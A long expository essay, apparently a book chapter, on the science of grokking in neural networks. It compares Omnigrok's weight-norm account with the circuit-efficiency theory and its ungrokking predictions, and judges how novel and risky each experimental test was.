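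The forum discussion produced a different explanation of why a fixed norm helps. Once a classifier ranks the correct answer first on every training example, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its outputs. If the correct answer has a score of 2 and its only rival a score of 0, the correct answer has a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02, although the network has learned nothing new. If the wrong answer is ahead by the same margin, as often happens on test data, doubling the scores increases the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. A fixed norm mostly prevents the network from lowering its training loss this way, so it has to improve in ways that may also help on new data.

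Another reader pointed out that, on this explanation, fixing the norm at any level should be enough, whereas on the weight-norm account the level matters. The measured U supports the weight-norm account for handwritten digits, since networks trained at a fixed but large norm did badly on test data. Still, the easy route may partly explain grokking on arithmetic. An *Omnigrok* co-author joined the discussion and agreed that a rule as simple as fixing the norm sounded too good to be true for all tasks. He said he would be surprised if it mattered much for training large language models.

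### Which paper showed it first

*Omnigrok* and *Towards Understanding Grokking* both present grokking on MNIST, and the second claims to demonstrate it "for the first time". The papers share authors, but their order still affects whether the MNIST result was use-novel, meaning that it wasn't used to build the theory.

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of *Towards Understanding Grokking* on 20 May 2022 and a revised version on 14 October. The May version has no experiment on digits. Its main text covers small models of addition and permutations, a transformer on modular addition, and related work. The revision added the claim of a first demonstration and the appendix that describes it. *Omnigrok* had been public since 3 October, eleven days before the revision, which cites it among the works that justify using large starting weights.

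*Omnigrok* came first publicly, but the dates do not show when anyone ran the experiment. A revision that appears in October can contain work from June, and the authors who worked on both papers would have known about the results long before either was out. *Omnigrok* describes its experiments in the abstract as guided by the theory of the L and the U, so the runs on digits may have followed from that theory. But neither paper rules out the possibility that somebody first tried large starting weights on MNIST because of the earlier paper, saw the delay, and that this helped to shape the theory.

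Five months before *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues already had evidence that large starting values can delay generalisation. In an appendix to the May version, they varied the size of the random starting values that represent the numbers in a small model of addition. The model generalised promptly when these values were small and did worse when they were larger. They explained this by analogy with particles, which are more likely to interact and form a crystal when they start close together. This was not yet the weight-norm account, because it concerned only the part of the network that represents the inputs.

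### How much could have gone wrong

Before either paper, other researchers had found that networks with large starting weights fit their training data easily and tend to generalise poorly. The revised *Towards Understanding Grokking* cites that work to justify its set-up. Anyone who knew this literature would have expected a network with α = 9 and 1,000 images to reach high training accuracy and low test accuracy. The new part of the prediction was that test accuracy would recover after long further training.

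Liu and colleagues had some reason to expect even the late improvement on MNIST before they induced grokking there. They had already measured how training and test loss varied with weight norm, and found that test loss was high at large norms and lower at smaller ones. They could also count on weight decay to reduce the norm eventually, which suggested that test loss would fall late in training.

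The step could have failed, because the measurement shows where networks end up when they train at a fixed norm from the start, not what happens to a network that first memorises its data at a large norm and then shrinks. Such a network might have kept its bad solution as its norm fell. Or the weights might have shrunk while the network was still fitting the images, which would have removed the delay. The theory requires training to be fast at a given norm but slow to change the norm, and the curves alone do not establish this.

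The result surprised a forum reader who had trained networks on addition modulo 113 and posted curves from five of those runs. They had expected networks to simply overfit, because memorising seemed easier for gradient descent to find, and called the importance of the starting norm a big update to their views. As far as they knew, researchers had plotted how the norm changes during grokking, but nobody had plotted grokking against the starting norm.

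As a rough illustration, suppose late recovery on MNIST has a probability of 0.9 under the theory, and someone who has seen the two curves but rejects the theory would give it 0.5. By Bayes' rule, this likelihood ratio of 1.8 should raise a reader's belief in the theory from 20% to about 31%. The ratio would be larger for the forum reader, who expected plain overfitting, so the result would be more persuasive.

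The freedom to choose α further weakens the evidence. For each dataset, the theory predicted only that some sufficiently large factor would produce a delay, not what that factor would be. The experiments used 3 for molecules, 6 for reviews, 9 for some of the runs on digits and 100 for digits with cross-entropy. If a run with α = 3 had shown no delay on the reviews, the natural response would have been to try a larger factor, not to give up the theory. The measured curves limit this freedom somewhat, because they show roughly where the two losses separate.

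Liu and colleagues describe the set-up as "a bit artificial". This is not a serious flaw in a test of a theory, since experimenters routinely create unnatural conditions to isolate a cause. The stronger objection is that large starting weights change several things at once, so the delay on MNIST could have a cause other than the one proposed in the theory.

### What else large weights do

One possible cause of the grokking is the size of the network's outputs before training. Jeffares and colleagues noticed that in their version of the experiment, these outputs were far larger than 1, although every target lies between 0 and 1. The network therefore has to learn from the data that all the answers are small. It can learn a correction that cancels its initial random output on the training images, but on a new image the same correction cancels only part of that output, and the remainder can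 easily be larger than the difference between 0 and 1.

They also measured the complexity of the learned solution, using a quantity they call effective parameters. They approximate each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, then add up the squared weightings and multiply the total by the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples, a prediction that averages all the labels equally gives a result of 1, and one that copies a single label gives 1,000. When test error kept falling after the network had fitted its training data, the results for training and test images diverged. By this measure, the network can treat images it has memorised differently from those it has never seen. This is a useful description of the late improvement, but it does not show whether the size of the weights or the size of the outputs caused the delay.

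An experiment could separate the two by subtracting the untrained network's output from every later output, so that predictions start at exactly zero while the weights stay as large as before. If the delay remained, the starting outputs would not be the cause. The run with cross-entropy is already some evidence that they are not, because that loss requires only that the correct score be well above the others, not that outputs be small. Another possibility is that large starting weights matter because they keep the network in lazy training for longer.

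In the online discussion of the circuit-efficiency paper by Varma and colleagues, a reader asked how their theory would explain *Omnigrok*. Rohin Shah answered that, on their view, grokking needs both a memorising and a generalising solution, the generalising one has to be more efficient, and the network has to learn it more slowly. He thought that MNIST normally meets the first two conditions and that large starting weights somehow make the network learn the generalising solution more slowly, though he did not know why.

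Another participant suggested that the Adam optimiser might be the reason. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the weight is. If the learning rate is 0.001 and a typical weight is 0.05, a step changes the weight by up to 2%. If the weight starts nine times larger, at 0.45, the same step changes it by about 0.2%, and the network needs nine times as many steps for the same proportional change. *Omnigrok* used the same learning rate at every norm, so large weights may only slow down training.

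Shah found this plausible but asked why it should slow the generalising solution more than the memorising one. If Adam slowed everything equally, the network would also take longer to fit its training data. The reply was that a network may normally learn both solutions too fast for anyone to notice which comes first, and slowing both makes the difference visible.

That answer can explain a longer delay between fitting and generalising, but not a change in the ratio of the two times. If a network fits its data at step 10 and generalises at step 100, a ninefold slowdown moves these points to 90 and 900. The gap grows from 90 steps to 810, but generalising still takes ten times as long as fitting. In the experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, large starting weights delayed generalisation about a thousandfold, from 100 steps to 100,000. A slowdown proportional to α would account for that only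 if α were near 1,000, far above the single-digit factors that produced most of the results in *Omnigrok*. Xu and colleagues also proved that ridge regression can grok under plain gradient descent, which does not rescale its steps as Adam does. So Adam probably lengthens the delay but is not its main cause.

The objection is still harder to dismiss than it looks from these numbers, because it also applies to the U. If networks at large norms train more slowly, some of their poor test results may come from stopping too early, even though their training loss was already near zero. As weight decay shrinks the weights, each Adam step also becomes larger relative to them, so under both explanations the network should generalise when the norm has fallen. A simple check would be to raise the learning rate in proportion to the fixed norm and measure the two curves again. If the right arm of the U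 came down, the optimiser would be responsible for at least part of its height.

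## The circuit efficiency theory and its first test

According to the weight-norm account, a network generalises once its weights are small enough, but this doesn't explain why a general rule should need smaller weights than a stored list of answers. Varma and colleagues offered an explanation in September 2023, arguing that a rule produces larger logits than a list does with the same weight norm, provided the training set is large enough. Other people had already published parts of this idea, mostly in blog posts and one appendix, which limits how much of the theory and its predictions can count as new.

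### What others had already guessed

Rohin Shah made his first guess at the cause of grokking in 2021, when he summarised OpenAI's workshop paper for a newsletter. He supposed that functions which only memorise are complicated, so training raises the probability they give each correct answer only to, say, 95%. The general rule is simpler, so training can easily push it to 99%, which lowers the loss from about 0.05 to 0.01. After memorising, the network moves more or less at random until it comes close to the rule, then its confidence in the rule quickly rises and it stays there. Shah saw one big problem with this guess, which was that it suggests larger networks should mainly get better at memorising, while he expected them to get better at generalising.

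A reader of the newsletter raised a related puzzle. If the rule is simpler than memorisation, trying random networks until one fits the data should find the rule first. Gradient descent finds the memorised answers first, so something must make the simpler solution harder for it to reach.

Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* also relies on a random walk, and it proposes that weight decay helps by narrowing the search. If the solutions that generalise lie near zero, weight decay keeps the network in that region. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge conceded that the original post had not explained why a random walk should drift towards these solutions and stay there. The addendum suggests that noise in the updates pushes networks towards flat regions of the loss, which take up more space than steep ones and probably generalise better. It adds that networks, once grokked, rarely seem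 to "un-grok". That may hold while the training data stay the same, but Varma and colleagues had just reported that networks do ungrok when enough data are removed.

Quintin Pope disagreed with Shah, arguing that gradient descent favours general circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A circuit that stores a single sum is reinforced by only one training example, and updates from all the others tend to erode it, whereas a circuit that handles fifty sums is reinforced fifty times as often. Pope therefore expected small circuits to merge step by step into more general ones, until a single circuit covered the whole task. Shah thought there was nothing between memorising and the full rule, at least in a task as clean as modular arithmetic. Pope also thought memorising was easy for a network. Shah replied that a network that already gave every correct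 answer a probability near 1 would have almost no gradient left, yet these networks kept changing.

Shah suggested a test based on his view that a network that has begun to grok is moving toward one solution, and does so slowly only because its gradients are tiny. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold at that point should therefore make it reach the solution about a hundred times sooner, which Pope's account did not imply. Readers tried this during the discussion. On modular addition, a hundredfold increase ruined the accuracy, and a tenfold increase worked in one person's runs but not in Pope's. On permutations, no increase helped. On modular division, a fivefold increase during grokking destroyed the network's progress, although the same learning rate worked very well from the start of training. The prediction was temporally novel and risky, and Shah accepted that it had failed.

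Nanda and colleagues came closest to the later theory. They worked out how their networks add, and found that the mechanism grows gradually while accuracy on new sums is still poor, so the network does not find it by chance. In an appendix of speculations, they argue that memorising becomes more complicated as the training set grows while the general rule does not, and that "the two must cross at some point". They also note that any network under weight decay can lower its loss by using larger weights. Memorising and the general rule should therefore be compared at equal training loss, where they expect the general rule to need smaller weights.

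When the 2023 paper came out, Shah compared his 2021 guess with it. He judged that he had been right that memorising gives less confident answers than generalising, and that there are no circuits in between, though he was less sure of the second claim and could imagine evidence that would overturn it. He accepted that he had been wrong about the random walk and that Pope had been right, because the general rule develops smoothly. His assessment seems fair, though he was judging by his own team's paper and left out the failed prediction about learning rates. The first claim also needs a qualification missing from the 2021 guess, because if the theory is right, memorising gives less confident answers only when there is enough training data, and should give more confident ones when there is less.

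Shah says the paper basically elaborates, formalises and confirms the theory in Nanda and colleagues' appendix. Davies and colleagues had also published a closely matching list of conditions for grokking earlier in 2023. Varma and colleagues added a measurable definition of "simpler" and experiments that follow from it.

### Three ingredients

The three conditions that Shah listed when asked about *Omnigrok* come from the 2023 paper, which calls them ingredients:

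1. The network can fit its training data with a memorising circuit or a generalising circuit, and only the generalising circuit works on new data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

"Circuit" has a loose meaning here. Shah explained in written answers about the work of Varma and colleagues that it means any way a network can reach a low loss. The core assumption, he said, is that a network can learn several of these in parallel.

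The second ingredient matters once a network has fitted its data. Larger logits would still lower the cross-entropy loss, and the simplest way to get them is to enlarge the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, roughly as if training also minimised an additional loss of (λ/2) × (weight norm)². Suppose both circuits can give every correct answer a logit of 10, the memorising one with a norm of 40 and the generalising one with a norm of 30. Their cross-entropy losses on the training data are equal, but the additional loss is 800λ for the memorising circuit and 450λ for the generalising one. Training accuracy is already perfect, but gradient descent can still lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, which also raises test accuracy.

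The experiments used the optimiser AdamW, in which weight decay doesn't act exactly like an additional loss. In January 2023 a forum commenter showed why this might matter, using a linear model that must output 1 for each of 100 examples. Each output is the sum of a private weight, used only for that example, and a weight shared by all the examples. Setting the 100 private weights to 1 memorises the data with a norm of 10, while setting only the shared weight to 1 fits the same data with a norm of 1. With ordinary gradient descent and weight decay, the output ends up coming almost entirely from the shared weight. Adam evens out the step sizes of all the weights, so when each step uses the whole training set, AdamW leaves every weight near one half and never reaches the smaller-norm solution. Varma and colleagues also trained their transformers on the whole training set at each step. Their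 networks do generalise, so the example doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that AdamW doesn't always favour the circuit with the smaller norm.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that uses two lookup tables instead of a neural network, for a task with 113 possible answers. On training examples, both tables give the correct answer a score of 1 and all others 0. On test examples, the generalising table does the same, but the memorising table gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The program multiplies each table's scores by an adjustable strength and adds the results to get the logits.

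If the memorising table has a strength of 10 and the generalising table a strength of 0, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.005 on the training examples and about 10 on the test examples. Swapping the two strengths leaves the training loss unchanged and lowers the test loss to about 0.005. Gradient descent on the training loss alone therefore favours neither table. Weight decay has to make the difference, so the simulation assigns the generalising table a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2 at equal strength.

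The speeds differ because each table's strength is the product of two numbers, which gradient descent adjusts separately. The first number starts at 0 for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising table. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other number, so the generalising table's strength at first grows at 0.005 × 0.005, or 1/40,000, of the memorising table's speed.

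With these settings, the simulation produces the usual grokking curves. The memorising table dominates early, the generalising table becomes noticeable around step 2,500 and then replaces it, and the total norm falls. Varma and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. When they raised the generalising table's norm from 1 to 4, making it less efficient than the memorising table, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

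The simulation's result is unsurprising, because Varma and colleagues chose its parts to have these properties. They present it as a check that the ingredients are sufficient, and don't claim that it matches the timing of any real network. It provides very little evidence about real networks. It is useful mainly because a verbal explanation of grokking can be missing a step without anyone noticing, and this one evidently isn't.

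Real networks differ from the simulation in several ways. In a 2024 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Vikrant Varma called the assumption of independent circuits "completely unrealistic", though he thought the simplified model still made pretty good predictions. In real networks, the two circuits share far more weights than chance would explain, probably because both build on weights that happened to start large. In the simulation, all the test answers flip from wrong to right at once, when the generalising table becomes the stronger one. In real networks, test accuracy passes through intermediate values such as 50%, which Varma attributes to the generalising circuit being more confident on some sums than on others.

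Each table in the simulation also has a fixed efficiency. But in one grokking run that Varma and colleagues examined closely, the logits they attributed to each of the two circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm of the whole network fell. Training apparently made the circuits more efficient, possibly by removing weights that had no effect.

The third ingredient, the slow learning of the generalising circuit, is the least well explained. Varma and colleagues borrow an idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out that a mechanism with several parts is learned slowly at first if each part is useless without the others. Memorised answers don't depend on one another, so a network can learn them one by one. But if a part were useless on its own, gradient descent would not start building it. Varma's best guess on AXRP was that a random network already contains very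 weak versions of the whole mechanism, as the lottery ticket hypothesis would suggest. He acknowledged that the paper leaves the slowness of generalising largely unexplained. The theory therefore predicts which circuit should eventually dominate, but that circuit's late development is an assumption based on observation.

### Why the amount of data matters

The simulation assumes that generalising is more efficient, and Varma and colleagues support this with an argument about the size of the training set. Suppose a network has finished training on D examples and then trains on the same examples plus one more. On average, it can't become more efficient. If it did, the new solution would also have been better for the original D examples, and training on those should already have led to it.

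A new training example reduces a network's efficiency only if the network would have answered it incorrectly. A network that has learned the rule already answers new examples correctly, so its efficiency stays the same however many are added. A network that has memorised its training data almost always gets a new example wrong, so it has to store another answer, which requires a larger weight norm for the same logits.

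Some invented numbers show what this leads to. Suppose every stored sum needs its own weights, and their squares add up to 1.2. The squared norm for memorising D sums is then 1.2 × D, which gives a norm of 11 for 100 sums and 60 for 3,000. If the rule always needs a norm of 30, whose square is 900, memorising is cheaper up to 750 sums and more expensive after that. This crossover is the critical dataset size, D_crit. (In real networks, stored answers share weights, so the norm needn't grow in this way.)

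The crossover depends on two assumptions. The first is that memorising is more efficient than the rule for tiny training sets. Varma and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it is hard to doubt for a set of, say, four sums. The second is that the task has enough possible examples. A table of sums modulo a small number might be so short that memorising all of it is more efficient than the rule, in which case D_crit would not exist for that task.

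The theory also implies that D_crit should not depend on the strength of weight decay, λ. Changing λ multiplies the weight decay penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it can alter how long the switch takes but not which circuit has the smaller penalty. Stronger weight decay also leaves a network with smaller logits, so the argument assumes that the same circuit has the smaller penalty at both small and large logits.

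An earlier result fits this implication poorly. Nanda and colleagues had trained networks on addition modulo 53 with 30% of the table, about 840 sums. The networks never generalised with λ = 1, but did with λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suspected that so few sums are easy to memorise, and that a network therefore needs stronger weight decay to learn the rule instead. The argument of Varma and colleagues implies that both values of λ should lead to the same outcome after long enough training. If so, the runs with λ = 1 would have generalised had they been longer. That is quite possible, since weak weight decay generally lengthens the delay, but the result as it stands counts slightly against the theory.

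The same experiments had hinted that networks need a minimum amount of data to generalise. With p = 113, networks grokked when they trained on 30 to 50% of the table and generalised immediately with 60% or more, but those with 10 or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes through their data. As with the first paper's curves, the runs were too short to distinguish a real limit from a very long delay. The efficiency argument avoids this problem, because it allows researchers to estimate D_crit by measuring how efficient each kind of circuit is, without waiting for any network to grok.

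### Measuring the cost of each circuit

That measurement was the theory's first test. The theory predicted that as the training set grew, the memorising circuit would need a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, while the generalising circuit would not. Testing this requires networks that contain only one of the two circuits.

To measure the norm needed for memorising, Varma and colleagues gave every sum in the training set a random answer. No rule connects the sums to their answers, so a network that fits them must have stored them, and its whole norm at the end of training can be attributed to memorising.

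Identifying networks that only generalise is harder, and it depends on the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had found. Their networks treat numbers like positions on a clock face and addition like rotation. The logit for a possible answer c is, up to scaling, a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for a few whole numbers k, called key frequencies. When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or p, and every cosine equals 1. Take 11 + 2 on a 12-hour clock, with key frequencies 1 and 5. The correct answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1 + 1 = 2. The neighbouring answer, 2 o'clock, scores 0.87 for the first frequency and −0.87 for the second, which cancel to 0. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, with p = 113, cosines at five key frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

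A network that adds in this way can only produce logits that follow such cosine patterns, and for p = 113 there are 56 of them. Varma and colleagues took a network's logits for all 113 answers to every possible sum and calculated what share of their overall size came from these patterns. They trained networks on large training sets and used those in which the share was above 95%.

They then repeated the training with different dataset sizes, strengths of weight decay and random starts, and recorded the logit of the correct answer, the weight norm and the number of training examples for each run. To compare runs with similar logits, they sorted them into six groups by logit size and plotted norm against dataset size within each group. The norm rises with dataset size for memorising networks, which need a larger norm to produce the same logits when there is more to store, but is flat for generalising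 networks.

Varma and colleagues also used the plots to estimate D_crit. Shah explained in his written answers that generalising networks usually have norms between 27 and 33, and that memorising networks reach this range at 500 to 1,000 examples. That is about 4 to 8% of the table, far below the 30% that Nanda and colleagues had used in their main experiment.

Efficiency varied widely with the random start. It varied much more among memorising networks than among generalising ones, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than generalising networks. Among generalising networks, the variation was large enough to hide the basic relation between norm and logits. Across all runs, a larger norm didn't seem to bring larger logits. The relation appeared only among runs with the same random start and dataset size.

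Daniel Filan, who interviewed Varma for AXRP, found this variation surprising because there can't be very many ways to add two numbers modulo 113, and he expected gradient descent to find the most efficient one. Varma replied that the cosine mechanism is a family of mechanisms that differ in the number of key frequencies and their relative strengths. This is plausible, because the five otherwise identical main runs of Nanda and colleagues settled on five different sets of three to five frequencies. Varma added that practitioners often train the same network many times and keep the best few, which they would have no reason to do if training reliably found the best solution.

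The variation makes D_crit less definite than the derivation suggests. Each run has its own crossover, which depends on the circuits it happens to learn, and Varma and colleagues call D_crit "an oversimplified concept". The variation also weakens the derivation, which assumes that training would already have found a more efficient solution if one existed. In practice, this holds only on average.

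### How risky was the test?

The test could have failed in two ways, and neither was very likely. One was that the norm needed for memorising might not have risen with the number of examples. But a network that stores 2,000 unrelated answers must also store the first 1,000, so the smallest norm that suffices can't go down. If training comes anywhere near that smallest norm, the rising lines are close to a mathematical necessity. Even a researcher who rejected the theory of grokking would have expected them.

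The flat lines for generalising networks were less certain in advance. Networks trained on more data might have used different numbers of key frequencies and so differed in efficiency, which would have needed explaining. But selecting only networks whose logits follow the cosine patterns made a flat line more likely, because it ensured that they all used nearly the same mechanism. These networks were trained on large datasets, so the estimate of D_crit assumes that the line stays flat down to 500 examples.

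Using random answers to measure memorising could introduce another error. With the true answers, a network can save storage by using the fact that a + b equals b + a, which it can't do with random answers. The effect should be small where it matters. With 6% of the table as training data, only about 6% of the training sums also have their mirror image in the training set, so the saving would be about 3% of the storage. With 30% of the table, it would be about 15%. Shah mentioned a more general worry, that the memorising circuits in networks trained on random answers may differ from those in networks that later grok. He raised it because the same plots seemed inconsistent with another of the team's expectations, that logits would grow as a fixed power of the norm.

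Before settling on the theory, Varma and colleagues had followed grokking runs by splitting the logits into the part that fits the cosine patterns and the remainder, which they attributed to memorising. They say these measures were "very useful" in forming a working theory. In one run they describe, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its highest. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the cosine part gave the correct answer a larger logit than the remainder did. The test loss began to fall at around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

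Anyone who had seen such curves knew that a network's norm falls as the generalising circuit takes over, so that fall can't count as a successful prediction. Neither can the claim that generalising is more efficient at the dataset sizes where networks grok. But the curves don't show how either circuit's efficiency changes with dataset size, and the networks with random answers were a different experiment. The result of the efficiency test was probably use-novel, though Nanda and colleagues had already stated the expected pattern in words. The paper doesn't show whether the team had compared runs with different amounts of data before writing down the prediction.

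The result does little to separate the circuit efficiency theory from its rivals. Shah thinks the explanations based on representation learning, large starting weights, slingshots and random walks all make no prediction about efficiency. Their supporters would rely on general knowledge, which already suggested that storing more answers takes more weight. A rough estimate puts the probability of the result at 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that raises a 20% belief in the theory to about 24%.

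The position of the crossover was a somewhat harder test than the shape of the lines. Networks grok on modular addition with 3,830 examples, so if the theory is right, memorising must already be less efficient than generalising at that size. A crossover at 6,000 examples would have counted heavily against the theory, but it came at 500 to 1,000. Even this was partly foreseeable from the falling norm in grokking runs, though the test compared two measurements that nobody had compared before.

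*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, credits the theory with two confirmed predictions, ungrokking and semi-grokking. These are deservedly better known than the efficiency result, because they were much harder to guess from general knowledge. The efficiency test contributed an estimate of D_crit from networks that never had to grok or ungrok. With that estimate, the theory predicts that a network that has learned to add modulo 113 will lose the ability if it continues training on far fewer than 500 sums, and keep it if it continues on far more than 1,000.

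## Ungrokking: losing generalisation when data are removed

A network that has learned to add modulo 113 can lose the ability if experimenters remove most of its training data and continue training. It still answers all the remaining training sums correctly, but its accuracy on other sums falls, sometimes almost to zero. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. They predicted it from D_crit, the critical dataset size, and as far as they knew nobody had reported it before.

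### From a crossover to a relapse

Suppose again that each stored sum adds 1.2 to the squared weight norm, while the rule always needs a squared norm of 900. Memorising the full table of 12,769 sums would take a squared norm of about 15,300, so a network trained on the whole table should end up with the rule. If training then continues on only 400 of the sums, memorising them takes a squared norm of just 480. For equally large logits, the weight decay penalty is now 450λ for the rule and 240λ for the memorised answers, so gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the memorising circuit and weakening the rule.

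Nanda and colleagues had found that weight decay removes what a network has memorised in the last phase of grokking, which they call cleanup. If the circuit efficiency theory is right, the same weight decay should remove the rule when there are few enough sums. Varma and colleagues made three claims about this relapse:

1. A network that has learned the rule relapses if it continues training on a subset smaller than D_crit.
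2. Final test accuracy changes sharply with the size of the subset, from near perfect to near chance, around D_crit.
3. Final test accuracy does not depend on the strength of weight decay, λ.

A sharp change is plausible because a network gives the answer with the largest logit. If the generalising circuit gives the correct answer to an unseen sum a logit of 6 and the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 5, the network is right, but changing those logits to 5 and 6 makes it wrong. A modest shift between the circuits can therefore flip many answers.

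### Why the strength of weight decay should not matter

The independence from λ is the least expected of these claims. More weight decay could plausibly make the relapse worse, since weight decay causes it in this theory, or protect the rule, since weight decay is a remedy for overfitting. λ also matters a great deal in ordinary grokking experiments. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a very small network trained on 80% of the table for addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with λ = 0.1 and in none with λ = 1.

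In the theory, λ does not affect which solution has the lower penalty, which is also why D_crit does not depend on it. With 400 sums, the penalties in the example are 450 for generalising and 240 for memorising when λ = 1, and 45 and 24 when λ = 0.1. Changing λ should affect only the speed of the relapse. When Filan asked on AXRP whether weaker weight decay should slow it down, Varma agreed that the theory predicts this. He was fairly sure he remembered seeing the effect, but the team did not publish that result.

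The claim can hold only for a limited range of weight decay. Without any, the theory gives no reason to expect ungrokking, and with too much, a network can't fit its training data.

The runs on addition modulo 10 don't contradict it either. Those networks started from random weights, so the share that grokked depends on how easily a network learns the rule as well as on which circuit training eventually favours. An ungrokking experiment starts with a network that has already learned the rule, so it is a cleaner test of which circuit training favours.

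### The experiment

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113. They then continued training on a small subset until accuracy settled, and measured accuracy on the other sums. They varied the size of the subset and λ.

Networks trained further on large enough subsets kept their test accuracy, while accuracy fell almost to zero on small ones. The drop occurred within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly. All three predictions held for modular addition.

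A more detailed set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, about 3 to 12% of the table, with ten random seeds at each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Networks trained on the smallest subsets fell back to poor test accuracy, and some trained on medium-sized subsets settled at intermediate accuracy. Test accuracy was about 70% at 800 to 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues had estimated D_crit at 500 to 1,000 sums from the weight norms of other networks, so the two ways of locating the crossover agree fairly well.

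Whether the change counts as sharp depends on the scale. Varma and colleagues call it a phase transition in the main text, but in an appendix they describe a smooth relationship between subset size and final accuracy in the detailed runs. The change takes place over several hundred sums, which is abrupt compared with a table of 12,769, but accuracy does not jump at any single subset size.

They also looked inside the networks, using their earlier split of the logits into cosine patterns and a remainder. As the subset grew, the ratio of the cosine part to the remainder rose steadily, by a factor of about a million over the whole range. This suggests that a relapsing network moves from the rule to stored answers, rather than just suffering general damage. The split is imperfect because both circuits favour the correct answer on training sums, so the cosine part includes some of the memorising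 circuit's contribution.

The networks trained on every sum in the first stage, including those later used to test them. Strictly speaking, they had not grokked, because grokking is a delayed improvement on unseen examples and they had no unseen sums. Their perfect accuracy at the start of the second stage could have come from memorised answers that they then lost.

The results on larger subsets largely rule this out. With λ = 1, weights that only stored the removed answers would have shrunk about a thousandfold after 7,000 steps. Networks trained on the larger subsets still got the removed sums right, which they could hardly have done without a rule. Still, starting from networks that had grokked on 30% of the table would have been a cleaner test.

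Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more tasks, which used other modular operations and permutations. This time they stopped the second stage after 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often nearly to zero. The position of the change did not depend on λ for most tasks, but it did for some, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The fixed number of steps may be the cause. If weak weight decay slows the relapse, some of those runs may have stopped partway through it, and longer training would bring the curves together. If the curves still differed after longer training, the theory would be at least partly wrong about those tasks.

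### One critical size or several

The starting point of training affects how much data a network needs to generalise, although in the theory it shouldn't, because D_crit depends only on how efficient the two circuits are. Networks that had already learned the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network that started with random weights needed about 2,000 to do as well. This difference is one reason Varma and colleagues consider D_crit oversimplified.

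Networks that began with the rule always converged to a lower training loss than networks that began at random, so the random starts had missed a better solution. Because the theory is about which solution is best for a given dataset, the lower estimate of the crossover, which comes from the networks that began with the rule, is probably closer to what D_crit was meant to describe. But those networks could also get stuck and keep the rule at dataset sizes where an efficient memorising circuit exists but is hard to reach, so neither kind of run gives the exact crossover.

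The theory alone does not predict the dataset size at which ungrokking appears; one has to measure the circuits first. On AXRP, Varma initially said that the team could predict the exact size, but when Filan questioned this, Varma conceded that the theory gives no quantitative prediction. Without a measurement, a change anywhere between a handful of sums and the 3,830 on which networks were known to grok would have been consistent with the theory.

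### The catastrophic forgetting objection

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often forgets the first. Researchers have studied this as catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Reviewers often asked how ungrokking differed, so Varma and colleagues added an explanation to a later version of their paper. They accept that ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, but argue that their theory predicts much more about it: the change in accuracy is sharp, doesn't depend on λ, and happens even if the experimenter removes examples without adding any.

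The point about removal is the best part of the reply. Ordinary forgetting has an obvious cause, because the new examples need different outputs and training changes the weights to produce them. In an ungrokking experiment, the network already answers every remaining example correctly and with high confidence, so the examples themselves contribute almost nothing to the weight updates. Catastrophic forgetting is therefore a weaker reason to expect ungrokking than it may seem.

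A researcher who had often seen networks lose skills they were no longer trained on might well have guessed that accuracy would fall, but the details would have been harder to guess. Varma said he would expect traditional forgetting to be gradual as the dataset shrinks. This sounds reasonable, though he did not cite measurements of ordinary forgetting for comparison.

Filan also asked whether the theory could explain elastic weight consolidation, a known remedy for forgetting which slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Varma answered that it could not do so directly. The remedy seems to rely on different skills using different weights, and the theory does not specify where in a network the circuits are. Forgetting may also have several causes, since a network can lose stored facts as well as general methods. So the theory explains one unusual case of forgetting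 but explains little of the rest.

### What the rival theories implied

When the paper appeared, a reader asked online which other explanations of grokking could have made the same predictions, because people should change their minds based on relative likelihoods. Rohin Shah went through the explanations one by one.

He thought the theory of slow representation learning implied that ungrokking should not happen. If a network generalises because it has finally learned an orderly arrangement of the numbers, removing data should not make it lose that arrangement. He thought the weight-norm account and the slingshot theory made no prediction about ungrokking.

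Under the random walk theory, a network that can wander away from a solution that generalises should sometimes stop generalising even when its data are unchanged. This had not happened in the team's experiments, which often ran for much longer than grokking takes. But if a network can't wander away, it should not stop generalising on less data either.

Shah's verdict on representation learning seems a little hasty. Liu and colleagues hold that a network finds the orderly arrangement when there are enough data to determine it. With 400 sums, many disorderly arrangements would presumably also fit, and a defender could say that nothing then keeps the network in the orderly one. Ungrokking would then be compatible with the theory. But the theory does not imply that a network would leave a good arrangement, so it did not predict ungrokking.

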